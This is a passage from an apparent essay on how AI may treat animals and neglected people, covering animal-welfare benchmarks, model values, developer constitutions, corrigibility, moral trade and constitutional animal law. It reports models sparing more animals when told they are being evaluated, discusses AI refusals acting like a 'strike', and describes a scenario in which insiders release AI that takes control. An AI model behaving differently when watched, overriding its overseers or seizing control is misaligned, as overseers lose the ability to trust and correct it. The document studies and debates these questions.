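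The results also varied widely by activity, with the models avoiding swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but camel rides in Morocco only 2% of the time. They tended to avoid activities whose effects on animals had received more publicity, though 13 scenarios are too few to be sure of this. If the pattern is real, past campaigns influence models through their training text, and animals that nobody has campaigned for get little protection.

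*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models will use extra fuel to avoid running over animals. Nine models drove tractors in a simulated harvest. Whenever an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it with no penalty or go around it, which usually took 2 units of fuel from a supply of about 200. The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they were able to steer around obstacles. In one version, the briefing included a statement that the model's team would be scored partly on whether it behaved as a moral agent, but did not mention animals. The other version left morality out.

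| Model | Animals driven over, morality in the briefing | Animals driven over, morality left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Most of the models clearly judged that a moral agent would spare the animals, yet hardly any spared them unless the briefing mentioned morality. Even then, the effect was fragile. The full briefing also included four short points about how the tractor works, and these raised the share of animals Claude Sonnet 5 drove over from about 3% to 18%. Real system prompts consist mostly of operating instructions like these. Sonnet 5 also drove over more animals when going around them used more fuel, from 17% at 1 unit to 39% at 8 units.

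All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farmed ones, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. In an earlier study by Jotautaitė and colleagues, models refused to continue statements about killing dogs, cats and dolphins but readily continued statements about killing pigs and chickens. Both findings are consistent with models protecting animals that people use or are fond of. They are also compatible with each other, because the wild animals in the first study, such as opossums and boars, aren't pets.

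We can't tell from these tests how an AI system would behave if it held real power. A model in charge of a country's farms would make decisions for years, deal with people trying to persuade it, and perhaps be able to rewrite its own instructions. The models in the tractor game may have driven over animals because the animals weren't real, and DeepSeek's reasoning mentioned that it was playing a game. Others may behave better when told what is being tested. Sonnet 5 drove over 19% of the animals in the ordinary test, 10% when told that the shift was an evaluation, and under 1% when told that the treatment of animals would be scored. Good results in one role also don't guarantee good results in another. Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash treated animals best as a travel agent and worst as a driver.

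The tests show that the treatment of animals currently depends heavily on who writes the system prompt. On a real farm, that would be the farm company or its software supplier.

### Which people's views models reflect

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared AI models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. Training on human ratings had moved the models towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people, and the models represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. Durmus and colleagues, also in 2023, found that a model's answers to international surveys most resembled those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking the model to answer as someone from another country brought its answers closer to that country's, but sometimes produced stereotypes.

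These models are long out of date. More recently, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made models choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries, and worked out the values that best explained the choices. GPT-4o valued a life in Pakistan more than one in the United States, so a model can reflect the opinions of rich Westerners without valuing their lives the most. But a model that favors people in Pakistan in a forced choice may still not understand what they want.

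Developers train models not to claim that they are conscious, since such claims can mislead users. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, found that in three models this kind of safety training also seems to have weakened belief in other minds and in the supernatural. Asked whether there is life after death, the models averaged −0.73 on a scale from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), while Americans averaged +0.61. The models also credited animals with less of a mind than people did, at 4.0 against 6.3 out of 10. A model with these leanings might badly misjudge the interests of religious people, such as those who regard their valley as an ancestor, and of animals, such as farmed hens. However, the three models are small and old, and the survey covered only Americans.

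Survey results can also be unreliable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that models' apparent cultural values changed a great deal with the format of the question, and that a model that resembled a culture on some topics often didn't on others. Tests of knowledge have a different bias. *Global MMLU*, by Singh and colleagues, found that about 85% of the questions requiring knowledge of geography in a widely used exam for language models concerned North America or Europe, so a developer could keep improving its model's score on that exam without the model learning anything about Malawi.

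There is hardly any evidence on whether models' answers match the views of stateless people and prisoners, because pollsters rarely interview enough of them to make the comparison.

### What developers have written down, and whom they asked

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document describing the character and priorities the company wants them to have. It lists many considerations for Claude to weigh when a request might cause harm, including the safety of vulnerable groups and the interests of non-human beings that matter morally. It doesn't specify how much a chicken's interests should count, or forbid Claude from helping a chicken farmer.

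OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, focuses more on whose instructions the model should follow. It puts OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of businesses that use the model, then the user's. It gives human safety and human rights a special status and tells models to treat people fairly whatever their ethnicity or religion. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and the Model Spec's central commitments also concern people. Both companies' documents therefore give vulnerable people some protection, but Anthropic's gives animals a clearer place.

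Models don't consistently behave as these documents would suggest. Anthropic's best model did better than OpenAI's best as a travel agent, but two OpenAI models spared more animals than any Anthropic model in the main tractor test. A line in a long document may affect behaviour less than the rest of a model's training or a system prompt does.

Developers have also asked the public what principles AI systems should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants suggested 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's. A model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test and was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in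 several countries to judge its models' answers and changed parts of the Model Spec that respondents disagreed with.

Asking a representative sample is fairer than leaving the decision to a few employees, but it does little for small groups. A random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would include about 100 in extreme poverty, enough to influence the result. But only 4.5 million of the world's more than eight billion people are reported to be stateless, so a sample of that size would often include none. Developers would have to recruit stateless people deliberately and give them a way to raise problems that the majority has never noticed. Otherwise, the majority could vote for principles that continue its neglect of them.

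A sample of people, however large, would not include hens or other animals. Someone on the panel would have to speak for them, and the other members would have to listen.

### Should companies teach AI to care about animals?

In *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals* (2025), Tse, Moret, Ziesche and Singer argue that developers should give AI systems at least a basic level of concern for animal welfare. They don't ask that these systems treat a chicken's pain exactly like a person's. They point out that proposals for aligning AI usually aim at human intentions, preferences or values and largely ignore animals, which are the great majority of moral patients. Their argument starts from the premise that we should prevent harm to animals when doing so requires little sacrifice from us.

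This argument is hard to reject because its premise is modest. Someone who thinks humans matter a thousand times more than hens can still agree that a tractor should go around a pig if the detour uses 1% of its fuel. Peter Carruthers might deny that we owe the pig anything, but even on that view a farmer has reason not to let a machine crush animals pointlessly.

The main objection is that a company shouldn't impose a minority's moral views on its users. Most people eat meat, and a few thousand employees in San Francisco have no mandate to change that. One model can also influence far more people than any campaigner. Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that an AI with hidden moral beliefs could push its users towards a narrow set of values and present this as kindness. They want users and communities to choose which values their systems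 promote, and many separate bodies to oversee AI instead of one.

The objection is strong when a user asks for a chicken recipe and gets a lecture, because the company is then using its product to campaign. It is weak when the user has left the choice open and the model chooses the gentler option. Someone who asks for a fun day out in Seville loses nothing he asked for if the model books a flamenco show instead of a bullfight. If he asks for the bullfight by name, the model might mention how the bull dies and then book it. It could also answer honestly when he asks how broilers live.

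A model that ignores animals isn't neutral. Jotautaitė and colleagues worry that models which treat harm to farmed animals as normal will reinforce that view in their users. But anyone who wants companies to add concern for animals should also consider what values other companies might add. A developer in a theocracy, for example, could say that it was only teaching basic concern for souls. If companies published the principles they chose for their models, users and governments could at least see and debate those choices.

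Letting users choose their AI systems' values protects people much better than it protects animals. A Rohingya community with its own AI system could make it respect Rohingya values, but a farm company could choose a system that ignores hens, which have no say in the choice. Preventing harm to third parties therefore requires some limits that no user can switch off, like those that laws against cruelty already set.

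### Obedient AI or ethical AI

As their systems become more powerful, developers face a larger choice between building AI that is corrigible and AI that acts on its own ethics. A corrigible AI accepts correction and follows its legitimate overseers, even when it disagrees with them. If its overseers don't care about chickens, it will help them run broiler sheds, but it will help close the sheds if they change their minds. An AI that acts on its own ethics might refuse to run the sheds at all. If it were powerful enough, it could stop anyone else from running them, but nobody could correct it if its ethics were wrong.

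Michael Dickens compares what these designs would mean for animals and other non-human beings, assuming that developers align a superintelligence. He thinks an AI with humanity's considered values permanently built in, as in coherent extrapolated volition, has a more than 75% chance of being good for them. He puts the chance above 60% for a corrigible AI. He ranks an AI locked into people's present values last, because he expects it to be "probably not terrible" but to miss most of the good that the future could hold.

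Dickens favours considered values because he expects concern for all sentient beings to follow naturally from what people already believe. He cites a 2017 poll in which 49% of Americans supported a ban on factory farming, far more than the share who avoid its products. He also relies on the survey in which ethicists condemned meat-eating more often than other professors did. A corrigible AI gives people time to reach the same conclusions, but he doesn't fully trust either people or a superintelligence to reach them.

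Dickens's first figure depends on reflection widening people's concern, which might not happen if they start out loyal to their own species. The option is also not yet available, so a developer that gave its system the final say today would lock in values much closer to present ones, including their gaps. By his ranking, the corrigible AI would be better than that.

The value of being able to correct an AI depends on how long people keep that ability and whether they use it. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose an ethical AI has a 75% chance of being right about hens and never changes. With a corrigible AI, overseers have a 5% chance each decade of deciding to protect hens, and nobody reverses that decision. In the last row of the table, this chance halves every decade because the overseers grow more set in their ways.

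| Chance that hens are protected after | 50 years | 100 years | 300 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical AI, 75% likely to be right | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Corrigible AI, 5% chance of reform each decade | 23% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| Corrigible AI, chance of reform starts at 5% and halves each decade | 9% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The corrigible AI eventually does better if overseers stay open to persuasion, but generations of hens suffer first. If overseers lock in their own views, the AI's willingness to accept correction does little to help hens or people with no influence over the overseers. If the AI obeys a dictator, for example, only the dictator can correct it, and a stateless family has no more chance than a hen of changing its instructions.

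An AI that acted on its own ethics could also fail neglected people by caring for them without giving them a say in their own lives. It might house the Rohingya well, for example, but still make every decision for them. A corrigible AI, meaning one that accepts human correction, would let them gain political influence if it operated under a real democracy.

Several designs fall between the two. Dickens mentions an AI with a small core of fixed ethics that accepts correction on everything else. The core could forbid torture, for example, but leave open whether to eat meat. This limits the damage from mistakes, but whatever goes into the core has to be right, because nobody can change it later. A rule to protect every human being would be much safer than a rule to protect every citizen, which would leave out noncitizens.

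Anthropic's constitution instead makes being "broadly safe" the highest priority for its model, Claude, above Claude's other ethical values. Being broadly safe mainly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without anyone knowing, including the model. Claude may still refuse, as a "conscientious objector", to take part in something it finds seriously wrong, but it may not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work or resist retraining.

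Suppose a company asks such a system to design a barn that holds twice as many broilers. The system could explain how the birds would suffer, suggest sturdier breeds and, in a bad enough case, decline. The company could then retrain it or buy a different one. This protects the birds less than an AI that stopped the company by force, but a refusal brings the problem to the attention of someone who might otherwise never have thought about it. If AI systems did most of the work, many refusals at once would resemble a strike on the birds' behalf. Overseers might respond by training the objections out, so this protection would last only if they wanted to keep it.

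Such a system might also give people time to test it. They could start with a corrigible AI and let it act more independently as they got better at checking its values. At each stage, they would have to decide whether to give up the power to reverse the next decision.

### Could concern for every sentient being endanger humans?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks impartial concern is itself a danger. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) starts from utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the most wellbeing, whoever has it. If AI systems could be happy, and a data centre could hold far more happiness than a city, a utilitarian might prefer a universe full of happy machines to one with people in it. Hendrycks argues that influential people at AI companies hold views of this kind. They could be dangerous without wanting human extinction, if they accepted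 a risk of it for a large enough gain.

Hendrycks imagines a scenario in which the public votes to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge. Some employees of an AI company see this as a terrible lock-in that denies happiness to countless future minds. They release AI systems that share their values and can take control, accepting the risk that this eventually leads to human extinction. He suggests that once AI can do most AI research, the US government should block utilitarians' influence within AI companies.

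Hendrycks's evidence about the companies is thin. He cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. He also lists marriages, a shared house and other links between staff and the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. He grants that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but his scenario needs only a few utilitarians with access to a powerful system.

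In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion, one commenter argues that a utilitarian can easily want humans to survive and stay in control, because AI systems might feel nothing or might suffer. Another points out that an AI with the wrong goals wouldn't maximise anyone's wellbeing, so even people who hope to create happy machines need to solve alignment first. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, welcomes the idea of one day building minds that surpass ours but calls wiping out humanity to get them "a grotesque tragedy in its own right".

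The first commenter also objects that Hendrycks rejects impartiality mainly because he dislikes where it leads. Slaveholders would also have disliked where it led. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an unwelcome conclusion is enough to refute a principle, though most people would consider their own extinction a better reason to reconsider a principle than a slaveholder's loss of his plantation.

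Hendrycks proposes a replacement in *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026), in which each agent adds up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how closely each individual is connected to the agent. The total is the sum of *c* × *w*, where *w* is an individual's wellbeing and *c* is connectedness, roughly the share of the agent's identity that the individual carries. A spouse who shares decades of memories has a high *c*. Information that millions of others also carry adds very little to *c*. Hendrycks gives illustrative values of *c* for a typical person.

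| Individual | Connectedness (*c*) |
|---|---|
| Oneself | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 |
| One foreign stranger | 0.00000000000063 |
| One chicken or fish | 0.000000000000000094 |

With these weights, the dog counts for as much as six billion foreign strangers. If the 811 million people in extreme poverty were all foreign strangers, they would together count for about 13% as much as the dog. The 3.9 trillion chickens and fish in Hendrycks's estimate would together count for less than 10% as much as the dog. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, criticizes this view for implying that enjoying one meal would matter more than feeding everyone in India.

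Hendrycks calls the numbers illustrative and gives two reasons why strangers would get some protection. Policies that help millions of people at little cost can still be worthwhile, and everybody benefits from living in a society that condemns cruelty to persons. The second reason does little for hens, who aren't persons in his sense. Under both, the very poor would depend, as they do now, on people who give their interests barely any weight and help them only when it is convenient.

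He hopes that AI systems will come to share long histories with particular people and so treat those people's wellbeing as part of their own. This might make an AI loyal to its users, but the users with the longest histories would mostly be those who could afford an AI companion, and a refugee without a phone would have no history with any such system.

Hendrycks's warning is most convincing against an AI that tries to maximise total wellbeing and answers to nobody. The proposal by Tse and colleagues is very different, because an AI can avoid needless harm to animals without maximising anything, and can treat human survival as a limit it never crosses. In his scenario, the danger arises because a few employees overrule a public vote, and people with different moral views could do the same. Corrigible AI would offer some protection, provided no small group could secretly change whom it obeys.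 Government control over which moral views may shape AI would carry a similar risk, since officials could use it to exclude concern for foreigners and animals as easily as to protect humanity.

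## Bargains between those who care and those who do not

People who care about hens may never persuade most other people, or the companies that build AI, to care too, but they could still offer to pay for better treatment. Most people who buy eggs from caged hens want cheap eggs and have nothing against hens, so they might accept a change in how farmers keep hens if they got something they valued in return. In a much richer society, a minority might be able to buy some of the protection it had failed to win by argument.

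### Paying a farmer to remove the cages

Suppose a farmer keeps 100,000 hens in cages and would lose $200,000 a year by moving them to an open barn. He doesn't think hens matter, but some of his neighbours do, and they would pay up to $300,000 a year to get rid of the cages. If they agree on $250,000, the farmer is $50,000 better off and the neighbours pay $50,000 less than the change is worth to them, without anyone having to change their mind about hens.

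*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In a pure moral trade, each side accepts because the deal makes the world better by its own moral view. The deal with the farmer is a mixed case, since he only wants the money. In Ord's example of a pure trade, Victoria is a vegetarian for the animals' sake, while her friend Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he gives up meat. Paul still thinks animals don't matter morally, but his small sacrifice sends several hundred dollars a year to poor people, and Victoria roughly doubles what she does for animals.

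Such deals are rare, mainly because the two sides can't easily trust each other. Victoria can't see what Paul eats, and it is even harder for her to know whether he would have given up meat anyway. Paul may not know either. The farmer may already have been planning to remove his cages because he expected a new law. Ord suggests that each side could deposit money and forfeit it for breaking the deal, but this doesn't show what would have happened without the deal. Payments can also encourage the harm they are meant to stop, for instance if a second farmer installs cages hoping to be paid to remove them. Ord expects buyers to stop making offers if the offers do more harm than good, which would limit the damage but also end the trade.

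Advanced AI could make these deals cheaper and more reliable. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible. They also expect people to have huge numbers of AI delegates with time to look for deals that nobody would notice today. Cameras could show whether the barn has cages before each payment. An AI auditor might read the farmer's private plans, judge whether he would have switched anyway, and tell the neighbours only its verdict.

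Some people would object to paying someone to stop doing wrong, which is what the British Parliament did when it compensated slaveholders. Who gets the money makes no difference to a hen, but a stateless family could reasonably complain that a government was selling them a nationality it already owed them.

Trade between two parties also brings limited gains if both always want more. Suppose two people each own a galaxy and want different things from it. At best, they find a way to use both galaxies that gives each person nearly everything she wants from both, or about twice what she would have had alone. The gains can be much larger when many people share an aim.

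### When many people care a little

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him and that he benefited equally from its relief whoever paid for it. People might therefore all be willing to contribute, but only if everyone else did. Poverty relief is an example of a moral public good, something many people want to exist for moral reasons but few will pay for alone.

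*Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020) gives the example of rich nobles and poor peasants. A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about his own. Giving a coin away is therefore worth only a hundredth as much to him as keeping it, so he keeps it. But if a tax takes one coin from each of a thousand nobles, the peasants receive a thousand coins, which is worth ten times as much to each noble as the one coin he loses, so he would vote for the tax even though he would never give to charity.

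Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, applies this idea to a future in which a million people each own a galaxy. They can spend their resources on private projects, such as simulated copies of themselves, or on a moral aim they all share, such as creating happy civilisations. Each person values spending on the shared aim a thousandth as much as spending on her own project, and doesn't value other people's projects at all. If *N* people each give one unit of resources to the shared aim, the total is worth *N*/1,000 to each of them.

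| People who commit | Units each person gives up | Units the shared aim gets | Value to each person of those units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Each person gives up a unit that would have been worth 1 to her if spent on her own project. Nobody would contribute alone, and a deal among a hundred people isn't worth making either. A thousand people break even, and with a million, each gets back a thousand times what she gave up, by her own standards. A dictator who owned all million galaxies would be in the same position as the single person in the top row, because nobody else could add to what he gave. He would spend everything on himself, even if he cared as much about the shared aim as everyone else.

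A second version of the model includes everyday needs. Ten billion people share $100 trillion equally, and each person's satisfaction is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + 0.000000000005*g*

where *x* is what she spends on everyday needs, *y* is what she spends on private projects, and *g* is what everyone together spends on the shared aim. Without an agreement, each person spends $400 on her needs, $9,600 on private projects and nothing on the shared aim. If everyone agrees to give the same amount, each dollar she gives comes with $10 billion for the shared aim. That is worth 0.05 to her, twice as much as a dollar spent on a private project. Everyone then keeps $100 for everyday needs and gives $9,900, so the shared aim gets $99 trillion.

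With these numbers, the agreement is worth making only if at least five billion people join. Davidson and colleagues are very unsure how much less people will value shared aims than private ones. They find a ratio of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. The possible need for many participants is an argument for spreading power widely, which also makes it more likely that someone with power cares about a neglected group. If one person in a hundred cares about hens, and ten people chosen at random hold all the power, there is a 90% chance that none of them cares about hens. With a thousand people, that chance is about 0.004%.

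### Why people would still free-ride

Each galaxy owner would do best if everyone else contributed to the shared aim while she used her own galaxy for herself. Economists call this free-riding. AI could draft an agreement to contribute, explain it to everyone and enforce it against those who signed, but people would still have a reason not to sign.

One solution to free-riding is a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. Nobody can benefit from it without signing, but one stubborn or confused person can block it. A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign is harder to block, but it gives each person a reason not to sign and to hope that enough others will.

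Suppose 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on the shared aim at one cent, and a contract will take $1 from every signer if at least 900 sign. If exactly 900 sign, the $900 raised is worth $9 to each person. Signing therefore gains you $8 if exactly 899 others sign, but loses you about $1 if more than 899 others do. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if everyone weighs these chances correctly, each person has about an 89.5% chance of signing, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time.

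Contracts among larger groups need enormous gains to succeed. With 100 million people who value the shared aim 0.1% as much as their private projects, the contract has a 99% chance of success. If they value it only 0.001% as much, success would still give each person $900 of value for $1, but the chance falls to 0.001%. This assumes that everyone decides once, without seeing what others do. Contracts with several rounds might work better, but the researchers spent less time looking for those.

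Technology could also create a new way to free-ride. If people can edit their own values, someone who expects to be asked for money could stop caring about the shared aim. The organisers would then leave her out, since she would no longer agree to pay, and others would fund what she used to want. But everyone who cares about the aim has the same reason to do this, and if they all do, nobody is left to pay. The organisers could announce that they will include everyone who ever cared, but people might rush to change their values before the announcement.

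Taxes avoid these problems because a government doesn't need each taxpayer's consent. Davidson and colleagues therefore favour spreading power widely and letting governments tax people to fund the shared aims voters choose. They are wary of a world split into millions of independent states, because nobody could make every state contribute. But taxation makes people pay for things they don't value, and a majority can decline to fund what a minority cares about. A small group of animal advocates would benefit only if many other voters cared at least a little about animals.

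Davidson and colleagues also suggest a much more speculative solution, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains vast numbers of beings who make decisions much as you do, your choice to contribute to a shared aim or to free-ride is evidence that many of them choose the same way. Even a dictator would then have a reason to contribute. But this works only on people who accept a disputed theory of rational choice and believe that such beings exist.

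### Voting for hens and shopping for eggs

California's ban on eggs from caged hens illustrates how people may support paying together for something they won't pay for alone. More than 60% of voters supported the ban in 2018, but only about 15% of the eggs Californians bought that year were cage-free. In *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025) attribute this gap mainly to free-riding. Cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more per dozen on average, and a shopper who pays extra improves conditions only for the hens that laid her eggs, while a ban covers all the hens.

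In their model, someone buys cage-free eggs if her concern about each dozen caged eggs is worth more to her than the price difference, *d*. She supports a ban if that concern is worth more than *d*/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of other people who buy caged eggs. With a million buyers in total and a price difference of $1, a concern worth just over a ten-thousandth of a cent per dozen would lead her to vote for the ban.

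Vukina and colleagues compared votes and purchases in 18,837 voting precincts. The gap between the two was wider where the price premium for cage-free eggs was higher, and narrower where more voters were registered with right-leaning parties, which the researchers used as a rough measure of how many people don't care about hens. Both results fit the model. But all the precincts voted on the same statewide ban, so the data can't show whether the gap grows with the number of people a ban covers, as the free-riding explanation predicts.

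*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) tested that prediction with real food and money. People could buy a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper one made with eggs from caged hens, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted in groups of about five or fifty on whether to ban the cheaper cookie. About 80% of those who had chosen caged eggs voted for the ban, but the gap between voting and buying was larger in the small groups, the opposite of what free-riding would produce. In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, Lusk suggests that people may be more public-spirited when they vote than when they shop.

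The experiment is only weak evidence against free-riding in California, because a ban on a few cookies helps very few hens even in a group of fifty. But the explanation matters for bargains that AI might arrange. A public vote would work whether people hold back because others aren't paying or because they care about hens mainly when they vote. A contract that binds everyone could solve the problem if people are waiting for others to pay, but those who care mainly when they vote may turn it down when a shopping assistant offers it.

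But a ban doesn't compensate those who lose from it. In the experiment, 22% to 43% of the people who had bought cookies bought none after a ban. Egg producers fear the same loss of customers. Pork producers have fought similar rules. *The Meat Industry's Tireless Effort to Keep Live Pigs in Coffins* (Groz, 2026) describes their support for the Save Our Bacon Act, which would have invalidated scores of state and local standards for meat and dairy. The bill was defeated later that year, according to Humane World for Animals' *Major victory*. Paying producers to change their barns might have given them less reason to fight the rules.

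### Where the bargain breaks down

Forethought's model assumes that people give more when each dollar achieves more. Davidson and colleagues note that in practice, people rarely give much more after learning that some charities do far more good per dollar than others. Someone who gives 2% of her income to good causes may go on giving 2% even if a deal makes each dollar a million times as effective. If everyone behaves like this, neither better coordination nor a wider spread of power will increase total giving. Still, even the small share that billionaires now give could end extreme poverty if they became a thousand times richer.

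Spreading power can even reduce giving. Suppose everyone wants $1 million for herself. Until she has it, she values a dollar for the shared aim only as much as a hundredth of a cent for herself. After that, she cares only about the shared aim. One person with $1 billion would give away $999 million. A thousand people with $1 million each would give nothing, even under a perfect contract, because if each gave a dollar, the $1,000 raised would be worth only ten cents to each of them. This doesn't make dictatorship a safe choice for neglected groups, because the dictator might care about monuments rather than poor people or hens, and nobody could overrule him.

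The model also assumes that nobody objects to the shared aim. Many people would object to ending chicken farming, because they like eating chicken or value farming as a tradition. Suppose 100,000 of the million galaxy owners want to end it, and the other 900,000 want to keep it. Better coordination helps the 100,000 pool their resources, but it also helps their opponents, who outnumber them nine to one, do the same.

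If the two sides are more evenly matched, they might agree to stop fighting each other. Ord imagines a supporter and an opponent of gun control who each planned to give $1,000 to opposing campaigns but agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. Animal advocates and farm lobbies could make a similar deal, but it would help poor people without improving the hens' lives. A bargain for better barns is more promising than one to end animal farming, because hardly anyone values the cages themselves.

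Some shared aims could harm neglected groups. Davidson and colleagues mention that people might coordinate to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would hurt prisoners, or to keep large parts of space as nature preserves. The researchers count the preserves as neither good nor bad, but they could be terrible if they contained wild animals whose lives were mostly suffering. Overall, the researchers expect coordination to do more good than harm, because most people's values aren't directly opposed.

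People may also prefer an aim they share with a smaller group to one that everyone shares. In an example by Davidson and colleagues, a nationalist values a unit of resources spent on her country at 0.01 and one spent on an aim all humanity shares at 0.0001. For each unit she gives, a deal with a billion fellow nationalists is worth 10 million to her, while a deal with all 10 billion people is worth 1 million, so she would choose the national deal even though she cares a little about everyone. Stateless people have no country to make such a deal for them.

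The poorest people and all animals have a more basic problem: they have nothing to bargain with. In Christiano's example, the peasants receive money because the nobles want them to have it. If the nobles preferred cathedrals, the same kind of tax would pay for cathedrals. Poor people could bargain if they had votes, much as small parties now support a government's bills in return for the one policy they care about most. A party representing stateless people could do the same, but only after those people had won the right to vote.

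A group that wants very little might do well even if it has little to offer. For example, a people who regard their valley as an ancestor want that valley rather than a share of the galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in their Forethought essay that views which are easy to satisfy should get a small share of resources, because this would take so little from everyone else. But they warn that a majority could ban things it doesn't value, even if a minority values them highly.

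### Threats

Bargaining also creates an opportunity for extortion. In an example from the same Forethought essay, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. If Bob gives in, he has fewer resources for the things he values. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, animals suffer only because he cared about them. Either way, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. An ordinary moral trade, by contrast, leaves the world better by at least one side's standards and no worse by the other's.

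AI could make threats a bigger problem, because technology that makes promises reliable can also make threats believable. Carrying out even a few threats could do great damage, since causing suffering may take far fewer resources than creating enough good to make up for it. Suppose a unit of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good. If people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, the harm would outweigh all the good that the other 99% could do. People with good values might also lose much of their wealth by giving in to threats that are never carried out, especially if they are unwilling to threaten others in return.

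Davidson and colleagues are less worried. They accept that a group with a shared aim may be easier to threaten, but don't expect threats to leave its members worse off overall by those members' own standards. They make an exception for people who care mainly about preventing bad things, who would face the risks of bargaining with less of the benefit. Many animal advocates fit this description, and for them a future with many bargains could be worse than one with few, unless something prevents the threats.

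One safeguard is to commit in advance never to give in to threats. If Alice believes Bob will never give in, she gains nothing by threatening him. But if she doesn't believe it, or has already committed to carrying out the threat, the animals suffer.

Another option is to give an AI negotiator a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what its owner really cares about. Suppose an animal charity builds its negotiator to care as much about the deletion of a meaningless file as about harm to a thousand hens. Someone who would have threatened the hens can then threaten to delete the file instead. If negotiations fail, they delete the file and no hen is hurt. According to *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), a surrogate goal doesn't make the other side worse off, unlike a commitment never to give in, and it doesn't require anyone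 to work out which side has the stronger bargaining position.

But Alice must believe that the negotiator really cares about the file, and even then she has no particular reason to threaten it instead of the hens. The charity could make its negotiator slightly less willing to give in to threats against hens, but this could leave the hens worse off if Alice threatened them anyway. A surrogate goal also wouldn't stop her from taking the charity's money, because the negotiator would give in to threats against the file as often as it used to for threats against hens.

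Governments could also outlaw threats of cruelty to animals, or ban the cruelty itself and enforce the ban well enough that nobody could credibly threaten it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. People who expected to gain from threats would have a reason to oppose it, and the animals could not vote for it.

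## Laws and institutions that speak for those without power

Neither animals nor stateless people can vote for the laws they need, including one that would give stateless people the vote, so someone else has to act first. Some countries provide for this permanently by writing duties to animals into the constitution, naming guardians for a river, appointing a commissioner for future generations, or giving a minority its own seats in parliament or a veto over the use of its land. The people who designed these arrangements assumed that human officials would carry them out and that later parliaments could repeal them, but advanced AI could change both.

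### Duties to animals in the constitution

In 1973 Switzerland became the first European country to give the state a constitutional duty to protect animals, according to the legal scholar Janneke Vink. A later clause requires the federal government to respect the "dignity of the creature" when it regulates genetic engineering. In *Federal Constitution*, the Swiss animal law foundation Tier im Recht reports a consensus that this principle applies to all law on how people treat animals. Humiliating an animal, or greatly changing its appearance or abilities, can violate its dignity even if the animal doesn't suffer.

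Germany added animals to its constitution in 2002, partly because of public anger at a court ruling in favour of a religious minority. Verniers, in *The impact of including animals in the constitution*, traces the change to the fact that constitutional rights, such as freedom of research or religion, overrode the ordinary animal welfare law whenever the two conflicted. Then the Constitutional Court ruled for a Muslim butcher whom officials had refused a permit for ritual slaughter. Animal advocates used the ruling to stir up a public outcry, and the Christian Democrats dropped their opposition to the change. Parliament added the words "and the animals" to Article 20a, which already obliged the state to protect the natural foundations of life.

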